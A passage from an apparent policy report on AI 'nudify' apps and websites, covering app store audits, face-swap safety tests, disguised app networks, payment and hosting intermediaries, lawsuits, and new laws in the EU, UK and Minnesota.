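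Some developers fixed their apps instead. A Polish company whose dress-up app had shown a woman topless replied that "the app should not behave in this way" and released an Android update the same day. When the researchers retested three of the January apps for the next audit, all three had stopped producing nudes but would still put a woman in a bikini. Counting only removals therefore understates the January audit's effect.

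The Tech Transparency Project's April audit, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, examined how customers find these apps. It reports that about 40 percent of the apps returned by its searches could undress a woman. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advert for such an app, and Apple sells and places those adverts itself. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, one of which openly offered to remove a real person's clothes. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine more nudify apps, and Google's led to two.

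One of the April apps was a wrapper around Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's own app would not undress the people in the test pictures, but the wrapper, built on technology rented from xAI, did. Its developer in Tokyo said "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", tightened the settings, renamed the app and raised its age rating from 16 to 18. If the developer really did not know this, it had put a model on sale without testing it, and xAI had left it to the developer to block such images.

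For the October audit, the researchers set up two Apple and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one of each. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that every account could download dozens of nudify apps and that both stores showed the accounts adverts for such apps. The controls were supposed to limit the boy to apps rated suitable for his age. But the restricted Apple account downloaded 24 nudify apps and the restricted Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

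When the stores removed apps during the investigation, the copies already installed on the test phones kept working.

By October both stores had blocked searches for four of the most obvious terms, and Apple had blocked one more. Google said it had suspended violating apps and restricted more search terms after hearing from the researchers.

### What the totals leave out

The three audits can't show a trend, even though their counts fall and then rise steeply. In April the researchers looked at no more than 70 results per store. In October they used twice as many search terms, went further down each list, and added broad terms that describe ordinary photo and video editors. They would probably have found more nudify apps in October even if the stores had not changed. To measure a trend, someone would have to run the same searches and tests every few months.

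The audits also count only the apps that got through. Apple and Google say they reject or remove many others, but neither appears to publish how many nudify apps it turns away. Someone searching the stores from outside might not be able to tell one that stopped 95 percent of these apps from one that stopped half.

The earnings figures need even more care. The market research firm AppMagic estimated that the January apps had earned $117 million, the April apps $122 million and the October apps $3.9 billion. The October total averages about $29 million for each of the 135 apps, compared with at least $3 million per app in April. The average probably jumped because the broader searches brought in popular editors that most people use for other things. Those editors probably also inflate the October audit's count of 5.5 billion downloads.

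Nudify apps made $3.9 billion from all their features, a figure that Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, wrongly gives as the two companies' own earnings. The stores take a commission of up to 30 percent, so Apple and Google made at most about $1.2 billion, and nobody knows how much of that came from people making fake nudes. Sherman is campaign director of UltraViolet, whose sister organisation led 55 groups in asking state attorneys general to act against both companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined them.

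Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* gives a far lower estimate, but for a narrower group of apps. It estimates that the ten highest-earning apps on Apple's store that had failed an independent safety test made a combined total of just over $186,000 in one month. That is about $2.2 million a year, again from all uses.

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that this income may explain why the stores have not been more vigilant. That seems doubtful for the apps found in January, because even the full 30 percent commission on $117 million is only $35 million, which Apple and Google would have shared over the apps' whole lifetimes. The cost of properly checking hundreds of thousands of apps seems a better explanation.

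### Apps with innocent descriptions

The test behind Indicator's estimate is the best evidence on what app review misses. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They could test only 155, mainly because the others didn't let the user supply both pictures or didn't work. They tried four times with each app to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using AI-generated images of a light-skinned man and woman and a dark-skinned man and woman.

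All four attempts succeeded in 109 of the apps, or 70 percent. Thirty apps refused every time. The other 16 refused some images and accepted others, and eight of those failed only on a picture of a person with dark skin. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit material but still produced it.

None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned nudifying, so a reviewer reading them would have found nothing to object to. Sorting the apps by popularity would not have helped either, because the researchers found no link between popularity and safety.

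The results measure what the apps can do, not how people use them, and most users may only want to see themselves as a film star. But 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes apps that look harmless in the store while their developers advertise them elsewhere for making nude images. The store description helps those apps appear to follow the rules, as "supports a calm mood" does for a supplement.

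This also helps to explain why the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) seemed to contradict these findings. It found no apps in either store that were specifically aimed at making nude images, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully. The stores do seem to be better at keeping out sellers who announce what they are selling, but they don't always succeed. Five months later, the sponsored app that openly offered to undress people was on Google Play.

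The failure rate was 80 percent on Apple's store and 59 percent on Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's rule for generative AI apps may account for the gap, since Apple had no equivalent. If so, a specific rule helps, though most of the apps on Google's store still failed. The gap may also exist because the two stores attract different developers.

### A network of disposable apps

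Some sellers go beyond an innocent description and hide an app's real function from reviewers. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, analysed a network of nudify apps in *Advertised by Design* (2026), and WIRED published an investigation of the network on November 2. Sellers presented the apps as language tutors, workout coaches or pet photo editors. Some of the apps showed reviewers a harmless function while giving other people a tool for making sexual images and videos from uploaded photographs.

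The investigators collected 444 linked app records over time, but those apps were not all on sale at once. On September 11, Google Play had 27 of them and the App Store had 21. News reports, however, gave the size of the network as more than 400. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight*, describes over 400 apps and websites as freely available across the two stores, and Sherman writes that Apple and Google continue to host them.

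That makes 48 listings, or about 11 percent of the records. The rest had presumably left the stores or never been published. The figures don't show whether the stores removed the missing apps or the operators abandoned them.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long an app lasted. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the WIRED article as reporting that the network had been publishing for around a year, at times releasing dozens of apps a week. If all 444 reached a store during that year, an average of between eight and nine arrived each week. With 48 on sale at a time, the average app would have lasted between five and six weeks. If only half were ever published, that would double to about eleven weeks.

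This calculation is crude because it assumes a steady flow and September 11 may have been unusual. Still, it suggests that apps were disappearing nearly as fast as they arrived, and that this didn't stop the business. The operators found customers through adverts on Meta's platforms, so they had no reputation to protect and could treat each app as disposable.

Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026). At its average pace, the network could publish 19 more in just over two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a later count, so it isn't clear whether the network replaced the removed apps.

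Apple held the developers responsible. It said that it reviews every app before publication and that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them". According to Apple, the developers then replaced the approved content with pornography and advertised it on another company's platform. This is a reasonable explanation of how a single app got through, but it is less convincing for a network that had been doing the same thing for a year, since by then Apple could have been checking what similar apps showed customers after approval.

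### San Francisco's letters

Governments have pressured the stores mostly through letters. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports that the city gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers.

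According to TechSpot, Chiu argued that both companies were "aiding and abetting" illegal sales of deepfake pornography, because they hosted the apps, handled the payments and took a commission. According to the letters, California law prohibits supporting services that create such material. Apple and Google could argue that Section 230 protects them from liability for apps that other people wrote. Chiu probably emphasized the payments because charging a customer's card is harder to describe as publishing someone else's words.

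Apple responded the same day. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, Apple had removed three of the eight apps, was terminating their developers' accounts, and had told four other developers to fix violations or face removal. Its statement didn't account for the eighth app. Google said only that it acts against apps that people report for breaking its rules.

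The 28 days ran out in mid-August, and by early December neither the city nor the companies appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or a final count of removals. The letters led to at least three removals, about a tenth of the number Apple alone had removed after an advocacy group sent it a list in January. They may matter more as a warning to Apple and Google that a court could hold them responsible, but only if the city is willing to sue.

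### Apple's new rules

On October 16, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the third audit, Apple changed its guidelines. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes the two main changes. Guideline 1.2 now expressly covers intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires apps to actively prevent and remove them. A new guideline, 2.5.19, covers "bait-and-switch" apps, whose developers present one purpose during review and switch to another after approval. Apple can remove these apps and also expel their developers from its developer programme.

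MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple had tightened its wording on developers' responsibility for pornography earlier in the year. Tsai, who develops software for Apple computers, points out that Apple's notice describes both kinds of app as already forbidden. Tsai also argues that app review can only punish a bait-and-switch after it happens.

Guideline 2.5.19 will probably change little, since the operators in the WIRED investigation already knew Apple would not approve. The change to guideline 1.2 could achieve more. Many developers of face-swap apps don't set out to sell nudity but have never added a filter, and a clear duty to prevent such images gives them a reason to add one. The Polish developer added one within days of hearing about the problem.

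It is too early to know whether the rule has worked. The apps in the November investigation were published before it took effect, so they are not evidence against it. Repeating the face-swap study on Apple's store would be a good test. If Apple's failure rate fell from 80 percent towards Google's 59 percent or below, while Google's stayed the same, that would suggest that the rule had helped.

### Developers who say Apple got it wrong

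Stronger penalties also do more damage when a store punishes the wrong developer. In a post on Apple's developer forum titled *Apple destroyed four years of work and never told us why*, a team of six describes losing its account. The team had offered one free app since 2022. In May 2026 Apple flagged the account for "dishonest or fraudulent activity" without saying which app, version or action it meant. The team says it asked six times over three months and received the same template reply twice.

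Developers of AI apps report similar experiences. In *3.2(f) triggered*, the developer of an AI role-play app says that reviewers repeatedly rejected it as "overtly sexual" without saying what to change. The developer changed pictures, voices and menus, raised the age rating to 18 and then received a termination notice. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, the makers of an AI photo editor say Apple accused them of repeatedly breaking the guidelines "in an attempt to evade the review process". Another developer, in *Pending Termination Notice After App Stuck in Review*, reports that Apple wrote in the notice that it may have used automation.

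Each of these posts is weak evidence on its own, because a dishonest developer would write much the same thing and Apple's side isn't public. The role-play app may really have been too sexual for the store. But Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, gives the posts some support. In posts quoted by Tsai, Shoemaker says that a separate fraud team used to issue terminations under section 3.2(f), and only for real fraud, such as fake ratings. Shoemaker says that since about the middle of 2026 the review team has issued them itself, with no apparent oversight.

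Shoemaker also admits keeping the guidelines vague on purpose, so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors could not argue their way around the wording. This vagueness is useful against sellers like those in the WIRED investigation, but it is much less fair to a small developer who is trying to comply, particularly when the penalty is losing every app.

Apple was more patient with Grok. In early 2026, after people had used Grok to undress women and children in photographs, Apple found that both Grok and X, the social network that includes it, broke its guidelines. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple asked for a plan, rejected an update because the "changes didn't go far enough", rejected a later version of Grok, threatened removal and eventually approved another version. This is a sensible way to get a developer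 to fix a product, but it kept an app with a serious and well-known problem available throughout. The team of six, by contrast, says it could not find out what it was accused of.

### Could the stores do better?

The simplest improvement would be to test apps again after approval. Daffalla and colleagues did their tests with only four pairs of pictures and ordinary phones. Where an app required payment, access cost between $5 and $8 on average. If each app took half an hour, one tester could check all 155 in about two working weeks, which is very little work for Apple or Google. Testers could start with every app that edits pictures of people, however it is described.

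Repeat testing would catch the careless developers, who seem to be the majority, but it would catch deceptive ones only if the testers looked like ordinary customers and came back at unpredictable times. The stores would also need to monitor the apps' adverts, because a deceptive app's description doesn't reveal its real use. Outsiders have been doing this work for the stores. Apple removed three nudify apps after an earlier report by 404 Media, but only once the journalists had supplied the links, and Google deleted three apps after Indicator sent an inquiry.

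Better identity checks would make it harder for a banned seller to open another account. The stores seem to know little about some sellers. Google Play gave only a first name for the developer of the app that offered to undress real people, and when the Tech Transparency Project tried to contact developers in April and October, its emails to four of them bounced.

They would do less to help the police or a court. Of the 70 Android apps in the face-swap study, only three came from developers with American addresses, while 13 came from India and ten from China. The investigators traced the disposable apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited, which reportedly removed signs of its connection to the apps after reporters contacted it. A seller can also register each new account in the name of another person or company.

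It may be more effective to look for links between accounts. AI Forensics and WIRED connected 444 records from outside, partly by analysing the apps' code and websites. Apple and Google also have payment details and login records, so they could presumably find such a network sooner and close all of it on one day. But two honest developers who hired the same contractor or bought the same ready-made code could also look like a network. A store that closes accounts in groups should let someone outside the review team check each one.

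Withholding payments could hurt these sellers most, because it removes the profit from a violation, while nobody can collect a larger penalty. Suppose a nudify app earns $2,000 a week and lasts six weeks. After a 30 percent commission, the seller makes $8,400. The store could instead hold a new developer's first 60 days of income, and keep it or refund customers if it found a serious violation. The seller would then make nothing and would still have paid for the adverts.

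An honest new developer with the same sales would have to wait two months for about $12,000, which a small company might struggle to do. The store could limit the hold to new accounts selling apps that edit pictures of people, but it would still close some accounts wrongly. In mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs*, Shoemaker says Apple already keeps millions of dollars belonging to developers it has wrongly accused of fraud. A store that profits from its mistakes has little incentive to correct them, so it should refund any money it withholds to customers or put it in an independent account.

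A hold would also miss sellers who collect payment outside the stores. WIRED found that customers of the disposable apps could pay with Apple Pay and Google Pay, wallets that a seller can connect to its own payment processor. If the sellers did this, the stores would have had no income to withhold, although Apple and Google could have blocked the sellers from using the wallets.

### AI health apps

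Much less is known about how the stores review AI health apps, and nobody appears to have audited AI therapy apps as the Tech Transparency Project has audited nudify apps. The closest comparison is the *JAMA Dermatology* review of AI skin apps, many of which lacked published evidence and input from dermatologists, so the stores evidently had not required either.

Anyone can see whether an app has produced a nude picture. To judge an app that checks moles, a tester would need photographs of moles that a laboratory had already diagnosed, and most bad advice from a therapy chatbot appears only in a long conversation. But some failures would be almost as easy to find as a nude face swap. A tester could open Calm Coach as an ordinary customer every month, ask whether to stop taking an antidepressant, and record the answers.

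## Nudify services outside the app stores

Better testing by Apple and Google would not affect nudify services that people open in a web browser or a messaging app. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, identified 181 websites in March 2026 that offered to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image or video. Together, the sites drew about 40 million visitors a month, counting a person once for each site they used. The institute also found at least 36 bots (automated accounts) offering the same service on the messaging platform Telegram.

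These sellers are harder to police than those in the earlier cases. They typically build on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, so no model provider can close their accounts. No store reviews what they sell either, whereas the disposable apps that WIRED investigated had to pass Apple's review. But their websites still need a server, a web address, customers and a way to take payment.

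### What an open model's licence can forbid

The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 under a licence that forbids certain uses, including breaking the law, exploiting children, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must pass on the same restrictions. One version of Flux, another open model, comes with a standard software licence that doesn't restrict its use.

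The Stable Diffusion licence reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise". But a copy on someone else's server can run without connecting to the developers' systems, so the developers may know how many people downloaded the model but not what those people did with it.

Fake nudes also have no marks linking them to the website that made them, according to Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Identifying the model behind the website would be even harder, particularly if the seller has modified it. One way to modify a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which lets a user train it to reproduce a particular person's face or body from a handful of photographs. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable LoRA adaptations that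 reproduce real people.

An image model's developer who learned that a nudify site was breaking the model's licence would have to find the seller and sue. Winning would end the seller's right to use the model, but the model files would still work. No developer appears to have brought such a case.

### The companies that serve the sites

In 2025 Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudify websites for Indicator, the news site behind the estimate of face-swap earnings. Based on the sites' code, Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Google let customers use their Google accounts to sign in to 53 of the sites.

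WIRED reported an estimate that 18 of the sites had made between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in revenue in six months. The upper figure is equivalent to about $36 million a year, but it is seven times the lower one, so the estimate mainly shows that the business is worth millions. One site examined by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, at up to 40 percent of the sales they brought in. If that is true, affiliates have generated at least $6.5 million in sales, but the site has a reason to exaggerate because it is recruiting affiliates.

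The institute's survey, a year after Indicator's, found a similar dependence on a few suppliers. Cloudflare served 104 of the 181 sites, and another American company, Vercel, served 28. Namecheap had registered 65 of the web addresses. The institute writes that nothing suggests these companies know what their services support. They may not know about many of the individual sites, but Indicator had publicly named Cloudflare and Amazon the year before, which gave both a reason to check.

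These companies have different amounts of control. A host can switch off the server. Cloudflare often only relays traffic between a site and its visitors, speeding up the pages and blocking denial-of-service attacks, so a site it drops may keep working, but more slowly and with less protection. A registrar can disable the web address, though the seller can buy another for a few dollars.

Losing a supplier can still close a site. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sharing fake pornography, shut down in May 2025 after announcing that it had lost data and that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently. Its years of videos and forum posts would have been hard to replace. A nudify site stores much less, and a seller who has a copy of the software can presumably move it in a day or so.

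Closing one site may also leave its operator with several others. In a closer study of 28 sites, the institute found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator, partly by matching their icons, contact emails and servers. A host could use the same clues to remove a whole group at once, but the operator could move the group elsewhere unless other hosts did the same.

### Meta's suit against the maker of CrushAI

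In June 2025 Meta filed a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong-based company behind a group of nudify services called CrushAI. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) explained that Joy Timeline had repeatedly got round Meta's advertising review after Meta removed its adverts. Meta asked the court to stop the company from advertising on Meta's platforms, but did not ask it to close CrushAI. No ruling appears to be public.

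Indicator had followed CrushAI for more than a year, during which it used dozens of web addresses and hundreds of advertiser accounts. Its adverts often avoided full nudity or showed it for only a few frames, so software that detects sexual content was less likely to flag them. A Particle.news summary, *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*, puts the alleged total at more than 87,000 adverts from at least 170 business accounts. Closing one account would therefore have stopped about 500 adverts on average.

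When it filed the suit, Meta announced software designed to recognise nudify adverts even when they contain no nudity. It had also begun sending other technology companies the addresses of violating sites, more than 3,800 by then. Intermediaries usually don't share such information with each other.

The adverts continued. On the day of the announcement, Indicator quickly found 13 active adverts for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudify services. Its later audits found these totals:

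| Period | Nudify adverts found on Meta's platforms | Services advertised |
|---|---|---|
| From June 11, 2025 to early September | 4,215 | 15 |
| From September 10 to about early December | At least 9,156 | 11 |
| From December 4 | At least 4,431 | 13 websites and 6 apps |

The second total is more than twice the first for a period of similar length, but Meta's enforcement didn't necessarily get worse. Indicator counted the adverts it could find, and it may have searched better each time. Meta had also removed many of the adverts in the first audit before Indicator contacted it. However, the audits show that thousands of adverts were still getting through months after the crackdown, and that Meta often learned about particular ones from a journalist.

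In the first of these audits, the operator of one blocked website also returned unusually quickly. By the time Indicator checked Meta's removals before publication, the operator had already run 330 more adverts through other pages and accounts. EU law requires Meta to show who paid for each advert, but advertisers had entered names such as "ddd" and "111". The disclosures in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, so Meta could evidently collect better information.

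Even a complete advertising ban might have little effect on the largest sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated that the ten most visited sites received 161 million visits in three months. Just over half came from people who went straight to the site, a quarter came from search engines, and less than 3 percent came from display adverts. Indicator found that the adverts mostly promoted smaller services, while the popular ones relied on adult websites and repeat customers. Some adverts led to scams that took customers' money without producing a nude.

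Blocking adverts would therefore mainly stop new sellers from growing. But customers know the biggest sites by name, so losing a familiar web address or a place in Google's results could hurt them more than it would hurt a disposable app. The booter sites that returned under new addresses lost most of their visits.

### How researchers found the banks behind spam

The best evidence for targeting payments comes from the trade in drugs, fake watches and pirated software once sold through junk email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues asked which part of that business would be hardest to replace.

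The researchers began with three months of spam and followed its links to the shops. They recorded who had registered each web address and who ran the servers, and grouped shops that belonged to the same sales programme. Then they placed more than 100 orders. With help from the company that issued their payment cards, they could see which bank had accepted each payment on the seller's behalf.

Sellers could get web addresses and servers cheaply from many companies, but few banks would handle their payments. Three banks handled the sales for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. To replace a bank, a seller had to find another willing one, submit paperwork and wait for approval, and could lose money that the old bank was holding back.

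*Priceless* (2012), by McCoy and colleagues, tracked the sellers' banks over two years while owners of drug and software brands used this weakness. A brand owner would order from a shop, identify the bank and report the sale to Visa or Mastercard. The card network, whose rules forbid illegal sales, would then press the bank to close the seller's account. The process required neither a court order nor the seller's real name.

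The complaints forced some programmes to close or stop accepting Visa cards, and sellers protested bitterly on their own forums. Others checked customers more carefully to avoid test buyers, which also drove away some real customers. The method worked best when brand owners kept placing test orders and complaining, because a seller who lost one bank would look for another.

### Card companies and Civitai

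Payment companies have since put similar pressure on Civitai, a website where people share open image models and LoRAs. In May 2025 its card processor stopped serving it because the site allowed explicit AI-generated content. That week Civitai banned models and images depicting real people, including celebrities. According to 404 Media, Civitai said the change was necessary to continue talks with other payment companies.

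This quickly removed many of the adaptations that people used to make fake nudes of particular women. But 404 Media reported two months later that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models. Civitai was also an easier target than most nudify sites because it was an American company with investors and lawful business to protect. It could give up one kind of content and keep the rest, while a site that sells only fake nudes would have to close to comply.

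### Cryptocurrency and app credits

Some of the conditions that helped McCoy and colleagues still hold for nudify sites. Many display familiar card logos, and an investigator could place a test order. The difficulty arises after the customer enters a card number.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed payments on its sample of 28 sites and found that card options often led to a company that sold the customer cryptocurrency and passed it to the site. The payment looks like a cryptocurrency purchase to the card network, even though the customer sees an ordinary checkout page. Lakatos and Mantzarlis name Coinbase, Mercuryo and PayPal among the services that some sites used, directly or through an intermediary.

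The spam research applies fairly well to this arrangement. A company still has to accept the card, and it has a bank, a licence to protect and a reason to answer Visa's complaints. Nobody seems to know whether three such companies handle most of the sales or thirty do. The institute didn't buy anything because it was unwilling to pay the operators. A police force or a card network could repeat the 2011 study without uploading anyone's photograph, by ordering credits from the 20 busiest sites and recording who took each payment.

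The research applies much less well to customers who already own cryptocurrency. They can send it straight to the seller, who can create a new receiving address in seconds, and no bank can close the account. One large site accepts 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruits people to collect money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The site can replace these people, but the payment services can close their accounts, and they may face legal trouble.

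Still, losing card payments could hurt sellers even if they can switch to cryptocurrency. The booters had that option, but their revenue fell significantly after PayPal dropped them. Suppose a nudify site earns $100,000 a month, half of it from customers who won't use cryptocurrency. Losing card payments for a month would cost it $50,000, while going offline for a day to change hosts would cost about $3,300.

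Many Telegram bots take payment in Stars, an app credit that customers buy through Apple's or Google's store and spend inside Telegram. Apple and Google see the purchase of Stars but not what the customer does with them. Telegram issues the Stars and hosts the bots, so it has more control over these sales than any one bank had over spam.

Telegram hasn't used that control very effectively. A 2024 WIRED investigation, which the institute cites, found that Telegram seemed to remove nudify bots only after journalists reported them, and that new ones soon took their place. Some bots tell customers in advance where to find the replacement. Telegram could make re-entry more expensive by freezing the Stars of every bot it removes.

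### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024, two years before his letters to Apple and Google, San Francisco city attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 nudify websites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Fortune (2024) reported that the operators were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Chiu's staff traced some of the operators by contacting search and payment companies that dealt with the sites, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

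In the first settlement, a company called Briver agreed to a $100,000 penalty and a permanent injunction (Daily Journal, *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case*, 2025). By February 2026 the city had served its complaint on eight defendants, and two had settled. It expected to win by default against at least three others, which hadn't answered, and was still trying to serve another. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, quotes Chiu as saying that 11 sites had shut down "at least in California".

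Early in 2025 Meré said that 11 sites were "no longer in existence", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. When the San Francisco City Attorney announced the Briver settlement that June, the office counted 10 that were offline or no longer accessible in California. By February the total was 11 again. One site may have come back, or the city may have changed how it counted. The city doesn't appear to have published a list showing which sites closed everywhere and which only blocked Californians.

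When a site blocks users in one state, that protects the state's residents much less from fake nudes than it would from bad therapy, because the victim of a fake nude isn't the customer. A site that blocks California still works in Nevada, and customers there can use it on photographs of people who live anywhere, including California. A teenager in San Francisco can also get round the block with software that disguises their location.

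The suit is still an achievement. It exposed operators who had hidden their names, and it closed or restricted around 11 large sites without a new law against nudify tools. But Indicator's later figures suggest that the market as a whole didn't shrink. Ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier.

In September 2026, Manhattan prosecutors seized the web addresses of 12 sites that sold fake pornography of about 1,200 people, after one victim complained. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that the prosecutors had not charged anyone and relied on a state law against spreading such images. The office did not release the sites' names, according to Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, so outsiders can't easily check whether the sites return.

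### Italy's order against Clothoff

In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order the British Virgin Islands company behind Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify sites, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The order doesn't itself make the site unreachable, although news reports often called it a block. The company has to comply, or Italian internet providers have to block the site.

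Clothoff's main address received 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The order plainly didn't stop the business worldwide, though it wasn't meant to. The total doesn't show whether Italians stopped visiting, and nobody appears to have published Italian traffic figures from before and after the order. Even those figures would miss Italians who switched to another site or disguised their location.

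### Laws against the tools

Until recently, most laws on fake nudes covered the pictures rather than the software that makes them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't ban the software, and a nudify site that sends each picture privately to its customer may never publish anything. The Justice Department seized websites carrying fake nudes of famous women in June 2026, but those sites had put the images online (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

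Three newer laws target the tools themselves.

| Law | What it forbids | Status | Reach over foreign sellers | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent | Applies from December 2, 2026 | Covers anyone selling into the EU | Questions to Apple, Google and Meta; no known fine |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Services that nudify images, even with consent | In force since August 1, 2026 | The state must find the seller and establish a court's authority over it | No known case against a seller |
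| UK Crime and Policing Act | Providing nudification tools | Became law on April 29, 2026 | Hard to prosecute someone who stays abroad | No known prosecution |

The EU ban covers products intended to make such images. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, describes a second test, under which the ban also covers a product that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical modification, unless it has adequate safeguards. An innocent description is therefore no defence, so the ban should reach face-swap apps without adequate safeguards as well as sites that advertise undressing. It is less clear how the test applies to an open model that makes such images only after someone adds a LoRA.

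On the first day of the ban, Mantzarlis (2026) reported with Benjamin Shultz in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest nudify sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a WIRED report, says that nine of the top ten were accessible and that eight removed clothing from a test picture of a woman who doesn't exist. The sites' only safeguard was a box users ticked to confirm they had consent.

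One day is too soon to judge the ban, but the result shows that the prospect of it hadn't persuaded most large sellers to leave. The only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Its operator may have had more to fear from an EU regulator, though one site is very little evidence. Some governments were also unprepared. Austria, for example, had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

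The maximum fine is also a weak deterrent for small sites. Large companies can pay up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small and medium-sized companies, which probably include nearly every nudify site, pay at most the lower of the two. A site with sales of €1 million could therefore pay at most €70,000. If it had a 20 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €14,000, which it could treat as a cost of doing business. The EU will have to get these sites blocked or cut off from their suppliers, because fines alone won't make them unprofitable.

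Minnesota's law is broader. It doesn't exempt pictures made with the subject's consent, and its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, objects that Grok would break the law if a woman asked it to edit a photograph of herself to show her in a bikini. xAI, which makes Grok, sued days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge hasn't yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

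Techdirt's objection is reasonable, but the missing exception also makes Minnesota's law easier to enforce. An investigator only has to check whether a site undresses a test picture. Under the EU's rule, a seller can argue about consent and safeguards, although a tick-box is a poor safeguard because it doesn't show whether the woman in the photograph agreed. A better version of Minnesota's law might require proof that users are uploading pictures of themselves and exempt medical and artistic work. It would be much less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, and compliance wouldn't be much harder to test.

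The way foreign sites responded to an older British rule suggests how they may respond to the new one. Since July 2025, sites that show pornography in Britain have had to check visitors' ages. In April 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could open 163 of its 181 sites from Britain, and only two checked ages. The regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 for not having age checks. Itai Tech was also one of the companies that hadn't answered San Francisco's complaint. The new offence of providing a nudify tool is more serious, but a prosecutor still has to identify the provider and bring them to court.

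Closing every commercial site would also not stop people who run the models on their own computers. The institute found communities on the forum 4chan that share instructions for doing this, with no seller, payment or advert involved. It has been a crime in Britain since February 2026 to create such an image of an adult without consent, so the law covers these people too, but the police are unlikely to find out unless someone shares the picture or the victim discovers it. Installing a model takes more effort than uploading a photograph to a website, though, so many of the sites' customers would probably not bother.

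## China's registration system for AI apps

In China, a seller needs official clearance before offering an AI service to the public, whereas no American agency has to approve an app like Calm Coach before it goes on sale. A Chinese app store can therefore check whether a chatbot is on a government list, which is much easier than working out whether an app sold as a relaxation coach is providing therapy.

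### Filing a model and registering an app

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt, so the rules mostly restrict deployment, although officials also examine the model behind a service.

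Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase. Regulators have applied it to fairly ordinary products, including a small chat and image program inside the messaging app WeChat.

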